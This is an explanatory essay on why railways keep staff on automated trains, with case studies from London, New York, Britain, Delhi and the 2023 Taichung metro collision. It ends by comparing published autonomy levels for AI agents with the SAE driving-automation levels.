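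Trains on both routes have a sensor that can detect something the size of a car about 100 metres ahead. The sensor's usefulness depends on speed, because a train's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. At a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, with no delay before the brakes act, a train travelling at 40 km/h stops in about 62 metres, so the sensor can prevent a collision with a stationary car. At 120 km/h the train needs about 556 metres, so the sensor can only make the impact less severe. The entry for preventing collisions with obstacles is "system" for both routes.

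The German standards bodies DIN and DKE addressed operating conditions in May 2025 with DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a specification of the "operational design domain" in rail. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. For the slow Japanese route, this description might include the 40 km/h limit, the types of level crossing and the sensor's range. A buyer could then compare two GoA4 trains by where each is fit to run, which isn't possible from the grade alone.

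The public's behavior would be harder to specify. MLIT bases the safety of open lines partly on people following the rules at crossings and staying off the track, and acknowledges that accidents involving trespassers still happen. Its panel wants railways to make the public understand that the safety of automatic trains will also depend on people doing this.

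## Why do some railways keep staff on trains that could run without them?

A person is on board for legitimacy if the train does not need them for any function in the IEC table or for any fallback duty. An attendant on a GoA3 train is not there for legitimacy in this sense, because the train still depends on staff in an emergency.

The test needs a second condition, because a catering assistant would meet the first. No function of train operation depends on the assistant, and the train would leave without them if they were ill. Staff are on board for legitimacy only if a law, an agreement or public opinion would stop the railway from running the train without them.

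Fallback is harder to judge, since almost anyone in uniform could lead passengers out of a tunnel. One check is whether a similar train already runs without that member of staff. If one does, the railway has another way to cover the duty, and safety alone probably doesn't explain why the person stays on the other trains.

### An attendant and an operator in London

The Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since it opened in 1987. At about 9:45 am on 30 October 2007, one of its trains left West India Quay with passengers but no attendant or other staff. It stopped at Westferry, where an attendant met it, and then carried on to Bank. Londonist's *Unmanned Train* (2007) printed the railway's statement that passengers' safety was never compromised and that the control centre could take control of any train.

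That was a single trip on which nothing broke, so it doesn't settle whether the attendant is necessary. In *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator*, FitzGerald (2019) interviewed an attendant, Mike Warwicker, who drives trains to and from the depot and takes over by hand when they break down, using controls hidden at the front. The railway's new trains keep this arrangement, with no cab but an emergency driving position at each end for the attendant, according to *Human Factors for Docklands Light Railway* by DCA, a design firm that worked on them.

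The attendant fails the test because a fallback duty depends on them. The Docklands railway could instead send a driver out to a stopped train, as unattended lines do and as the Kelana Jaya line did before its 2021 collision. Passengers would probably wait longer for help, and the railway would have to keep drivers on call.

If Transport for London removed attendants from the Docklands Light Railway, it would also have to replace their other work. The railway's 45 stations have no dedicated staff, according to Transport for London's 2024 announcement *More accessible journeys for DLR customers as a new pre-booked assistance trial*. On the Underground, a disabled passenger can turn up at a station and ask for help with the journey. The Docklands railway does not offer that service, although it began a trial of assistance that passengers book ahead. Inspectors and police patrol the network,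 but only the attendant is on every train. Transport for London might therefore have to spend some of the savings on platform staff.

When the Victoria line opened in September 1968, its trains drove themselves between stations, while the operator worked the doors and started the train. Because the designers had moved the door controls into the cab so that one person could run the train, automation replaced the guard's job rather than the driver's.

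The Victoria line operator still does both jobs and, as on any GoA2 line, watches the track, so this operator fails the test too. Why the line has not moved to a higher grade is a separate question. In 2012 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, promised driverless Tube trains within a decade. Supporters expected them to save wages, prevent drivers' strikes and allow more frequent service. Unions objected, citing safety, cost and the loss of staff. In December 2024 a later mayor, Sadiq Khan, confirmed that no plans for driverless trains would go ahead.

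Trains may need staff even if the automatic equipment works perfectly. The transport writer Christian Wolmar has argued that the Tube's builders did not provide escape routes for passengers, so staff have to lead people off a stranded train. He concludes that a driverless train would still need a "train captain", which would cancel part of the savings. If he is right, an automated Victoria line would have an attendant as a fallback, much like the one on the Docklands Light Railway.

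### New York's conductors

The dispute in New York is about the conductor, the second member of staff on most subway trains. The operator drives from the front, while the conductor rides in the middle, works the doors, makes announcements and helps in emergencies. The IEC's table counts both as staff, so removing the conductor would not change a train's grade.

The two-person crew came about through earlier automation. The first trains had hand-operated doors and a conductor at the end of each car, according to *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders* by the Effective Transit Alliance, a campaign group that opposes compulsory conductors. In the 1920s, new equipment let one person work all the doors on a train, which made a crew of two possible.

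In 1994 the Transport Workers Union agreed to let some trains run with only an operator. According to Workers World, a socialist newspaper, the trains had to be shorter than 300 feet, or about four cars, and could run that way only outside peak hours. Those limits look like safety rules as much as protection for jobs, since a short, uncrowded train has fewer doors to watch and fewer people to lead through a tunnel in an emergency.

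The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, then tried to go further on the L line. It planned to have computers drive the trains from mid-2005, with an operator in the front cab for emergencies and no conductor. METRO Magazine reported that Roger Toussaint, president of the union's Local 100, called this "a dangerous gamble". A subway spokesman replied that the plan was based on careful study, peer review and an extensive safety certification program.

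Newman (2006) reported that an arbitrator, Richard Adelman, ordered the MTA in August 2005 to put conductors back on L trains. The MTA argued that an operator could check the doors on a television screen and make the announcements, and its officials testified that this was safe, but Adelman ruled against it again in February 2006. Both times he found that the MTA had broken its agreement with the union, so the rulings did not establish whether a full-length train with one member of staff is safe.

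In later contract talks, the MTA asked for one-person crews on the L and 7 lines, then withdrew the demand in the hope of concessions on health care. Railway Age reported that in 2009 an arbitration panel found "no evidence" that this had worked. Management, at least, treated crew size as something it could trade for money.

The union has also sought a law requiring two-person subway crews. Legislators have introduced versions of such a bill in every two-year session since 2009, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026). One passed in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. Five watchdog and business groups thanked her for the veto, according to Trains' *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*.

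The veto message stated that "OPTO is safe," referring to one-person train operation. Jefferson reports in *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* that one-person trains already ran on the A, G, M and 5 lines and on all the shuttles, and that ending this would also have cost $10 million by some estimates.

The 2026 bill, as amended, deals with the second objection by requiring a conductor on every train except where the MTA may already do without one, so the MTA would not have to add conductors. Both chambers passed it in the first week of June, according to *Subway staffing* (Stark-Miller, 2026). In August, the New York State Senate still listed no signature or veto.

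Local 100's contract expired in May 2026. The union's executive committee rejected a proposed replacement on 20 November, mainly over penalties for absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). State law keeps the terms of an expired transit contract in force, so the old limits on one-person trains probably still apply.

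#### The union's safety case

The union's main argument is about emergencies. TWU's *New Push for NY Legislation Requiring Two-Person Crews on Subway Trains* (2026) quotes Rasheta Bunting, a blind passenger who has had to leave a train between stations three times, once in a blackout, once after a car derailed, and once after a person riding on the roof was fatally injured. With an operator at the front and a conductor in the middle, two trained people can respond, and no passenger is more than half a train from one of them.

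Dustin Jones, who uses a wheelchair, has traveled only in the conductor's car for 15 years. If something goes wrong or another passenger is behaving strangely, Jones can knock on the conductor's window and does not have to move between cars. The union adds that conductors call the police and that a uniform deters crime. The 2026 bill goes further and describes conductors as first responders in a terrorist attack. (It also states that an average of more than 10,000 passengers board each rush-hour train, which can't be right. Workers World, which is hardly hostile to the union, puts a full train at just over 3,000.)

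Another argument for keeping conductors is that, without them, an emergency on a computer-driven train would be left to an operator who had spent the shift doing very little. In Labor Notes' *Subway Automation Threatens Jobs and Safety*, Steve Downs, a train operator and union member, says the operator of such a train becomes "a machine-minder", whose job is to stay awake and press a button every 20 seconds to prove it. This argument fits the evidence on monotony at GoA2 and is better than the one about terrorism.

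The union's members also have an interest in protecting their jobs and the union, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Another worker told Labor Notes that fewer staff would have less contact with each other, which would make it harder to organize.

#### The case against a second person

The MTA has estimated that one-person operation could save $221 million a year, according to Streetsblog's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022). Andrew Rein, president of the Citizens Budget Commission, a watchdog group, puts the savings at more than $440 million as conductors retire or move to other jobs. His estimate appears in NYU Marron Institute's *Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*, along with a warning that the MTA could be $800 million short of cash starting in 2030. Both figures are far larger than the $10 million in the veto debate because they include savings from removing conductors from other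 trains, which the amended bill would rule out.

Opponents of the bill would rather spend the money on more frequent trains. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026), a joint statement by several groups, notes that the MTA's last two capital programs include $10.4 billion for modern signals. It argues that the bill risks wasting that investment by preventing the MTA from running trains as the signals allow.

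They also argue that conductors are unusual. Researchers at New York University looked at about 400 rail lines around the world and found that about 6 per cent had two operators, while the rest had one or none. NYU Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* describes the study as having given the MTA and the governor a "credible counternarrative". The institute therefore played a part in the dispute, but if a second person were essential, it would still be hard to explain why so few lines have one.

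Effective Transit Alliance's *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* cites safe one-person running in New York since 1996, but this was on shuttles and at off-peak hours, so it is little evidence of how one person would empty a full train at rush hour. The international count includes crowded trains, but it records staffing, not how evacuations went. On the other side, Bunting's experience shows that conductors are useful in an evacuation, but not that an operator with outside help would have failed.

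A conductor on a full-length New York train does not count as staff kept for legitimacy, because the doors, the safe start and part of any evacuation currently depend on the conductor. On a weekend G train, the operator does all of this alone. The labor agreement prevents the MTA from giving the operator all of this work on longer trains, regardless of the MTA's view on safety, and the bill would make that restriction permanent.

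### Guards who must be on board

Some British agreements provide for driver-controlled operation, in which the driver takes over the guard's job of working the doors but other staff still travel on the train. Train companies like this because, where the rules allow, they can still run a train when no guard is available. They would have to cancel it if a guard were compulsory.

In 2018 Greater Anglia, which runs trains in the east of England, agreed with the RMT rail union that drivers would control the doors on all its intercity and regional trains. Under the deal, most of these trains may not run without a guard, who may still work the doors in exceptional circumstances. Trains can run without a guard on routes where they were already cleared to do so, such as Ely to Stansted Airport.

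This is close to a pure case of keeping staff for legitimacy. The driver performs the guard's main function, and some of the company's trains run without a guard. But the clause about exceptional circumstances leaves the guard with a fallback duty, though perhaps a rare one.

Merseyrail, the local railway around Liverpool, had planned to run its new trains with only a driver. After a dispute with the RMT union, it agreed that the driver would start closing the doors only after a signal from the guard. The guard's judgment is now part of a safety function, so under this procedure the trains cannot run without a guard.

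That exposes a weakness in the test. Two parties who want to keep a job can write a duty into the operating procedure, which makes the train depend on the person who performs it. The duty may be useful, since the guard can see things on a platform that the driver may miss. But the rulebook alone will not show whether the railway kept the guard because the doors needed checking or added the check to justify keeping the guard.

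### Delhi's gradual withdrawal

In December 2020, PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India's first-ever driverless train operations* (2020) announced that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would launch the country's first driverless trains on the Delhi Metro's Magenta Line. It said full automation would "eliminate the possibility of human error", but staff remained on the trains for more than four years.

The railway may well have needed staff on its trains for some of that time. SYSTRA (2026), an engineering firm that worked on the project, reports that its teams reviewed the line's existing systems between 2020 and 2022 and proposed improvements for the move from GoA2 to GoA4. The announcement described the trains as driverless before the engineers had finished that work.

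The withdrawal itself took about a year. Construction World describes the stages, which the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety, the safety regulator, approved:

- In May 2024, the metro took out the doors between the cab and the passengers and began to phase out the driving console. An operator stayed in the cab.
- By August 2024, operators could move freely through the train.
- The metro then put an operator on only every second service.
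- In May 2025, it removed them altogether.

Business Today's *Delhi Metro Magenta Line becomes driverless* (2024) gives a different chronology, in which only every third or fourth train had an attendant by July 2024. Construction World's account is later and more detailed, so its dates are probably better. In both accounts, there was a period when only some trains on the line had staff on board.

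During that period, no function could have depended on having someone aboard every train, because the next train ran with nobody aboard. The control centre could already do much of the work. On the Pink Line, another Delhi line that the metro was automating, controllers could start and stop trains, work the doors and handle emergencies remotely, according to *Driverless Metro Trains begin their journey in Delhi Metro's longest corridor* by JICA, the Japanese agency that helped to finance the line.

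The operators may still have been there partly as a fallback, since an operator on the next train could reach a broken-down train sooner than a driver from the depot. But the spacing of the stages suggests that they were also there to satisfy the regulator, and perhaps passengers, while the metro built up a record of running without them. Of all these cases, the operators on every second train come closest to meeting the test for legitimacy.

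The metro had a practical reason to automate fully, since removing a cab makes room for about 40 more passengers. Construction World expected the Pink Line to reach full automation within three or four months of its report on the Magenta Line. By March 2026 both lines had opened new sections, according to SYSTRA.

### Six reasons to keep someone on board

The cases include six reasons for keeping a person on a train. These reasons differ most in what would have to change before the railway could remove that person, which the last column below lists.

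| Reason | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | The Victoria line operator watches the track and works the doors | Equipment that takes over those functions |
| Fallback | The Docklands attendant drives a train that has broken down | Drivers or rescue staff who can reach the train quickly |
| Passenger service | The Docklands attendant works on a line with no dedicated station staff | Staff at stations |
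| Labor agreement | New York trains longer than 300 feet carry a conductor | A new agreement |
| Legal requirement | The Delhi regulator approved the removal of operators in stages | The regulator's approval, or a change in the law |
| Public reassurance | New York passengers want a conductor they can see | Passengers' confidence in trains without one |

The last three concern legitimacy, meaning acceptance by workers, the law and the public. Better technology does not remove them directly, though it may help persuade people.

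Staff in nearly all these cases are on board for more than one reason. The 300-foot limit in New York is a term in a labor agreement, but it also limits how many passengers one person has to evacuate. Delhi's regulator had legal power over whether the operators could be removed, and presumably used it to make sure the trains were safe.

Safety and reassurance are especially hard to separate when the danger comes from other passengers. IEC's table has no row for preventing assaults, so the test would miss the safety benefit if a conductor's uniform deters an attacker. If the uniform only makes passengers feel safer, it is reassurance. The passenger who sits in the conductor's car may be getting both. In the union's 2026 poll, 87 per cent of respondents supported a law requiring two-person crews but only 61 per cent opposed one-person crews, which suggests that some had no firm view about what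 the second person is for.

The form of a rule affects how long it lasts after the original reason for it is gone. Delhi's regulator could approve each reduction in staff as the evidence came in. In New York, the MTA and the union can revise the limits on one-person trains whenever they negotiate a contract, although they have not agreed to do so for the trains that matter most. A statute would be harder to revise. If the 2026 bill became law and the MTA later installed equipment that closed the doors safely, monitored the platform and let controllers manage evacuations, the law would still require a conductor, who would by then be there for legitimacy.

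## What does the presence of staff achieve?

Some metros put an attendant on every train of a line that can run without one. *Unattended Train Operation*, from Community of Metros, a benchmarking group of metro operators, describes how researchers at Imperial College London found this arrangement and named it "Attended GoA4". The researchers, who presented the work in 2015, pointed out that the formal grades assume anyone on board is needed to operate the train, whereas these attendants were there for other reasons, such as customer service.

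The usual justification for such an attendant is that passengers find it reassuring, and surveys can test that to some extent.

### Do passengers feel better with staff on board?

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, completed a project in July 2026 on whether passengers and railway workers would accept trains without drivers. DLR's *Autonomous rail transport* (2026) gives the number of passengers surveyed as more than 1,500, and DLR's *Support for and acceptance of GoA3+ in passenger rail transport* has the percentages:

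| Type of service | Would accept automated trains | Would actively support them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance | 36% | 13% |
| Regional | 44% | 19% |
| Suburban | 53% | 22% |

The first column probably overstates how many people would ride, because someone could accept autonomous trains in DLR's sense and still refuse to board one. DLR's example of acceptance is agreeing that "I wouldn't mind" if an autonomous train ran through the neighborhood in place of a conventional one.

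The survey also can't show what an attendant adds, because its percentages combine trains without a driver and trains without any staff. DLR's *Acceptance conditions for automated rail transport* explains that "GoA3+" covers both. Many respondents did worry about who would help them on the spot if something went wrong. That might be why acceptance falls on longer journeys, where a stopped train is likely to be further from help, although DLR does not give a reason.

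The 519 European passengers in the survey described earlier, which distinguished between the grades, found GoA4 less acceptable than GoA3. This is the most direct evidence that an attendant changes how people feel about an automatic train.

Passengers may also want staff on board because they worry about other passengers. The German science news service idw reports a representative survey in Berlin about driverless minibuses. It found that 67 per cent of respondents would ride in one, while about 20 per cent would not board any vehicle without a human driver. Nearly 40 per cent said they might feel unsafe without a driver because of the other people on board. Women were especially concerned, because the space is cramped and fellow passengers can be unpredictable. A metro train has more room than a minibus, and its driver sits behind a door, so the finding probably applies better to an attendant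 in the passenger car than to a driver.

Neither the Berlin study nor DLR shows whether these worries fade once people have ridden. In the Berlin study, 80 per cent of those who took a test ride felt safe or fairly safe. The difference between that figure and the 67 per cent who said they would ride is weak evidence that experience helps, because the questions were different and people who turn up for a test ride are probably keener than average. DLR states that pilot projects increase acceptance and names the automatic trains in Nuremberg as an example, but gives no figures from before and after.

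The surveys are evidence that many passengers would rather have staff on board. None of them measured whether people stop traveling when a railway removes its attendants, or whether having an attendant attracts passengers who would otherwise stay away, so those stronger claims are still assertions. The New York union's claim that a uniform deters crime is also an assertion, though a plausible one.

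### Are trains safer with a guard?

On some British trains a guard works the doors, and on others the driver does. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a safety body owned by the rail industry, compared accidents between platform and train for the two kinds of train from 2010 to 2015. It used a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries, which counts each injury as a fraction of a death. According to the trade publication Railway Technology, the rate was 1.35 per billion passenger journeys where a guard worked the doors and 0.87 where the driver did.

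The driver-controlled trains therefore had a rate about 36 per cent lower. The absolute difference is tiny, at roughly one death, or the equivalent in injuries, per two billion journeys.

These figures are good evidence against the claim that letting drivers close the doors is obviously dangerous, but poor evidence that guards make things worse, because the two groups of trains run on different routes. Driver control may be more common where platforms are straight and well lit and cameras give a clear view, which would make it look safer. Crowding could make it look more dangerous if driver-controlled trains are mostly busy commuter services. The figures are also more than a decade old.

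The comparison is also about who controls the doors, not whether a second member of staff is on the train. On many Greater Anglia services, the driver controls the doors and a guard still travels. If a guard on such a train helps someone who has slipped at the platform edge, any benefit counts in favor of driver control.

Whoever closes the doors needs enough time to check that the train can leave safely. Tom Lee, RSSB's director of standards, told Railway Technology that the industry's train dispatch standard sets no time limit for this decision. It requires "sufficient time", allowing for the location and the type of train. The safety of driver control may depend in practice on whether timetables allow that time.

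A platform accident rate leaves out most of what the unions say a second person is for, such as leading people out of a tunnel, dealing with a threatening passenger or helping someone in a wheelchair. In the New York dispute, the evidence about this work came mainly from individual passengers. DLR's researchers identified more than 100 tasks that drivers and on-board staff in Germany perform today. They found some in official regulations, but learned of others only from workers' accounts.

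*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, covers running trains with nobody on board situation by situation. It has separate headings for starting a train at a platform, restarting one that has stopped between stations, derailment and obstacle detection. An operator who works through the list has to decide what will replace the attendant in each situation, which is more useful than comparing average accident rates for trains with and without one.

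### What does a railway save by running trains without staff?

Most of the evidence on cost comes from metros that run, or could run, unattended trains. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) used questionnaires and interviews with members of two benchmarking groups. Its data from 23 lines suggested that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30 to 70 per cent.

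The saving in wages depends on whether the remaining staff are paid more. If a line cuts its staff by 30 per cent and raises everyone else's pay by 20 per cent, its wage bill falls by only 16 per cent, because 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. With a 70 per cent cut and the same raise, the bill falls by 64 per cent.

Lines that can run unattended also cost more to build, in the experience of seven metros. Two metros estimated an internal rate of return of 10 to 15 per cent, which is the yearly return on an investment after accounting for the timing of its costs and savings. These estimates are weak evidence because there are only two, and each metro was assessing its own project.

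Automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, or one about every 86 seconds. They also appeared to be more reliable, though the data were limited. Some of that difference may be due to age, since a new line usually has new track, signals and trains. Cohen and colleagues wanted statistical analysis once there were enough data, and expected the length of line capable of unattended running to triple within ten years. Their figures are based on evidence from 2015 or earlier.

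An attended GoA4 line gives up part of this saving, because the railway pays both for equipment that can run the train alone and for someone to ride on it. The line may still gain flexibility. *A survey on the acceptance of unattended trains* (Morast, Voß and colleagues, 2023) notes that conventional railways have had to cancel trains because drivers were ill or on strike. A line with attendants avoids such cancellations only if its trains are allowed to leave without them.

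### The Taichung collision

On 10 May 2023, a train on the Taichung metro in Taiwan hit part of a fallen crane. The collision killed one passenger and injured 15 people, including the attendant. The line runs at GoA4, so the train did not need an attendant to operate it.

The Control Yuan (2024), Taiwan's government watchdog, investigated the accident using the safety board's factual findings. It described the attendant's job as a temporary passenger-service role. The metro company thought people in central Taiwan were not used to metros, so it put staff on trains during early operation to answer questions, guide people on and off, and keep them from getting caught in the doors. The Control Yuan mentions no passenger survey in its account of this reasoning.

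That day, workers on the roof of a high-rise were using one tower crane to take another apart. A long steel truss broke loose and landed across the tracks just beyond Feng-le Park station as the train stopped at the platform.

Seven seconds later the doors opened. The attendant stepped out and faced the back of the train to watch passengers get on and off, as the procedure required. A security guard on the platform heard the noise, turned, saw dust and then the truss, and radioed the station master while heading for the end of the platform. The departure chime sounded and the attendant went back inside. The train left 26 seconds after the truss fell.

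Two seconds after that, the guard raised a hand to tell the attendant to stop the train. The attendant saw the gesture but did not understand it, went to the front window, and saw smoke and then the truss. The attendant called the control centre and took out the key to the manual driving panel, which has an emergency brake button. A controller answered six seconds later and asked for the message. Six seconds after that, the train hit the truss at 43.7 km/h.

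#### Who could have stopped the train?

Several people had some warning, and the train's equipment could also apply the brakes. The table gives times in seconds after the truss fell. The collision happened at 43 seconds.

| Who or what | First warning | Way to stop the train | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centre | 1 (power alarms), 31 (attendant's call) | Remote emergency stop | 20 to 30 seconds |
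| Security guard | 10 | No stop button on the platform | Not applicable |
| Passengers | About 23 (dust ahead) | Stop button on the train | Works only at the next station |
| Attendant | About 28 to 31 | Emergency brake under a locked cover | 15 to 16 seconds |
| Detector bar on the train | 43 | Automatic emergency brake | Acts at once, but only on contact |

The attendant's time comes from the safety board's final report. As Taipei Times (2024) reported, the attendant needed 15 to 16 seconds to unlock the cover and had 12. The Control Yuan puts the time available at about 13 seconds, which would still have been too short. (The English version of FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024) has staff opening the cover. In the Chinese version, the investigator says only that the attendant tried to.)

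The company locked the cover so that passengers could not press the button by mistake. That is a sensible precaution on a train that nobody normally drives, but it also kept the one member of staff on board from using the brake.

Controllers told investigators that they needed 10 to 20 seconds to work out where a train was and about 10 more to stop it. The company's chief of operations put the total at about 20 seconds, according to Taipei Times (2023). By either estimate, the control centre could not have stopped the train in the 12 seconds after the attendant called, even if the controller had understood the call immediately.

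The control centre had an earlier chance to intervene. The falling truss cut power to the opposite track, and alarms began to appear one second after it landed. There were 302 by the time the train stopped. Most were silent, and the text was small. The power came back by itself within seven seconds, so the controllers turned to the power supply at stations and asked staff to check for people stuck in lifts. Three of the six people on duty were at lunch. The controller covering the main line was viewing a different part of the network and brought up Feng-le Park only after the crash.

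The station master radioed the control centre twice, first to report smoke and then to ask for an immediate stop, but got no answer. The guard had no button that would stop a train. Locked boxes at the platform held a switch to cut the track power, which would have kept the train in the station. If the power had been cut after the train started moving, the train would have coasted on towards the truss. Passengers could press a stop button in the car, but Taipei Times (2023) reported that on a moving train this takes effect only at the next station.

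The safety board found that the main causes were how the crane was operated and weak rules on construction beside the line. But the truss had been lying on the track for 26 seconds before the train set off, and holding a train at a platform is much easier than stopping a moving one.

#### Being there, noticing and being able to act

The attendant was at the station or on the train for all 43 seconds. For most of that time the attendant could not notice the truss because they had been told to face the other way. After noticing it, the attendant could not act in time because the brake was locked.

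Being on the train, noticing a danger and being able to act on it can fall to different people. At Taichung, the guard was the first to notice something on the track but had no way to stop the train. The controllers could stop it remotely but did not know anything was there. A railway can employ an attendant without providing the view, controls or training needed to act in an emergency, and most passengers would not be able to tell.

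To be able to act, staff also need authority. Under their manual, attendants were to use the emergency brake if something fell on the track and report it immediately. But the safety board found that the company had no clear procedures authorizing staff to halt trains and no standard way to signal that a train must stop quickly. The guard's raised hand, for example, was not a standard signal, although the attendant was looking straight at it.

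GoA4 formally assigns emergencies to the system, the control centre or both, but neither prevented the collision at Taichung. The system could react only on contact with the truss, and the control centre needed more than the 17 seconds between the train's departure and the collision to respond. The attendant saw the truss before either detected it, but the GoA4 column of the IEC table has no entry for an attendant.

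Having an attendant on board clearly helped after the crash. The attendant had been thrown to the floor and bruised, but stopped a passenger's bleeding, reported the injuries and moved people to the rear car. Some passengers opened a door and got out before the control centre authorized an evacuation, and station staff persuaded them to go back. The station master then led 46 people to the platform, about 13 minutes after the collision.

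The truss had pushed one passenger out through a window, and she had fallen beneath the train. The control centre sent the injured attendant to inspect the train and track alone, under a procedure that did not include looking under the train. Firefighters did not look there on their first search either. Maintenance workers found the passenger nearly 50 minutes after the crash, and she was dead when rescuers brought her out.

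Giving the attendant a usable brake was simple. Five days after the collision, the company began running trains with the cover open. From 6 June it kept the cover closed but unlocked, and trained attendants to reach the button within three seconds.

By a rough calculation, an attendant who saw the truss at the same moment, but needed only three seconds to reach the brake, could have stopped the train more than 60 metres short of it. If the train accelerated evenly to 43.7 km/h over the 17 seconds before it hit the truss, it covered about 103 metres in that time. The attendant would have pressed the brake after 23 metres, when the train was doing about 21 km/h. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the train would have stopped about 16 metres later.

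The company also changed what staff look for and how they warn each other. Attendants now check the track ahead at each station. Platform staff cross their raised arms to signal an emergency stop, and if a train has not yet left, they can try to keep its doors from closing. When power to the track or station fails, controllers hold every train at a platform until staff have checked the line.

The safety board recommended emergency stop buttons on platforms, which would have let the guard act before the train left. Improving the control centre's power alarms took longer. According to the Control Yuan, that work began in June 2025, more than two years after the collision, and the contractor had a year to finish it.

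## How do current schemes rank AI agents, and what do they leave out?

Most published schemes rank AI agents by how little a person has to do while the agent works. Few record who would notice a mistake, who could stop the agent or who would repair the damage. Rail grades have a similar gap, as the Taichung collision showed.

The schemes modeled on the levels of driving automation for cars usually take the numbers and lose much of the standard behind them.

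### What the car standard contains

SAE International first issued its standard, J3016, in 2014. Its purposes, according to *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), include clarifying the driver's role while automation is running, helping lawmakers decide what a rule covers, and providing a shorthand. An SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how the standard began as common terminology for technical work and later expanded to cover human roles.

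Like a rail grade, each level describes how work is divided. The standard covers steering, speed, watching the road and responding to it, fallback, and operating conditions (formally, the operational design domain).

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Driver | System does one, driver the other | System | System | System | System |
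| Watching the road and responding | Driver | Driver | Driver | System | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Driver | Driver | User, after an alert or an evident malfunction | System | System |
| Operating conditions | Not applicable | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | All conditions in which humans can drive |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 gives the system the job of watching the road, and the step to Level 4 gives it the fallback. The step to Level 5 changes only where and when the system can drive. A Level 4 shuttle that can only drive around one business park has the same division of work between human and system as a Level 5 car.

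Under the fallback entries, the user has to take over when a Level 3 feature fails, and if the user doesn't, the car may do something crude, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the system itself has to reach a "minimal risk condition", the car's equivalent of a stopped train, even after a complete loss of power.

Several other rules disappear when people copy only the numbers:

- A level applies to the feature in use at the time. One car can drive at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town.
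- A role is what the design expects of someone. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the twin of the SAE standard, gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver.
- Systems that step in only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, don't count towards the level. A car at any level can have them.
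- The standard doesn't set safety requirements.

The operating conditions are the hardest part for outsiders to determine. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, argues that the manufacturer has to describe them because they are tied so closely to a product's design that no third party could discover all of them by testing.

Most people know the driving levels from a one-page chart that SAE International (2021) lets anyone copy. It describes some features as driving only "under limited conditions", but has no room to list those conditions. In September 2026, SAE International's new edition replaced the short level names with longer descriptions. Level 3 used to be "Conditional Driving Automation", and its new description includes both the defined conditions and the need for a human to drive after an alert. SAE still warns, in capitals, that these descriptions "are NOT the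 definitions".

SAE also describes the levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that people keep treating the levels as a ranking. This is understandable, since the system at each level does everything it does at the level below. But SAE can fairly object to the idea that a higher level means a better car.

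(The standard lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms. The agent schemes that borrow from it mostly call their scales levels of autonomy.)

### What the person has to do

The closest adaptation of the car levels comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They rank an agent by how many tasks it performs without its "principal", usually the person or people directing it:

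- A.0: the agent acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it automates a single task.
- A.2: it automates a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control.
- A.3: it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4: it can do every task alone in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
- A.5: it does every task without oversight.

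The agent levels adapt the car levels but change who handles failures. A Level 4 car handles its own, whereas an A.4 agent still relies on a person when it leaves its normal circumstances or misbehaves. That makes A.4 closer to Level 3 for cars, though someone who knew the car standard might reasonably, but wrongly, expect an A.4 agent to need no help. At A.3, the agent consults a person, a role with no clear equivalent among the car levels.

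Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the autonomy level to be read alongside scales for the complexity of an agent's goals, its generality and its "efficacy", meaning its power to change its surroundings. Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment, so an agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same level, E.3, as one with limited control of physical objects.

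The efficacy scale has three environments: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. A coding agent that can delete a live customer database without asking anyone doesn't fit well into any of them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the essay with the five user roles, focuses more on what the user can do and lists the controls an agent must offer at each level. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any point and edit it. A consultant may only be able to ask for changes. An approver signs off on consequential actions and can choose beforehand which ones need approval. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

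The essay's example of a user requesting a report on the economic impact of generative AI shows the difference between a consultant and an approver. The agent might ask a user acting as a consultant what they want from the report, whereas with an approver it picks a format, a short document with bullet points, and asks for a yes or no.

In this scheme, the user loses controls as the agent needs less help, but the two don't have to go together. On a GoA4 line, controllers can still hold a train at a platform or send someone to drive it. An agent that never needed help but let its user redirect it at any moment would have no obvious place among the five levels.

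*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a proposal from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, ranks agents by what a person approves. Level 0 systems only give information or advice. At Level 1, a person approves each action. At Level 2, the person approves a plan, such as reorganizing a body of code, and the agent then makes dozens of changes without asking again. At Level 3, people set a boundary and the agent decides everything inside it. For example, it might be allowed to approve expenses up to $1,000, or to change development systems but not live ones.

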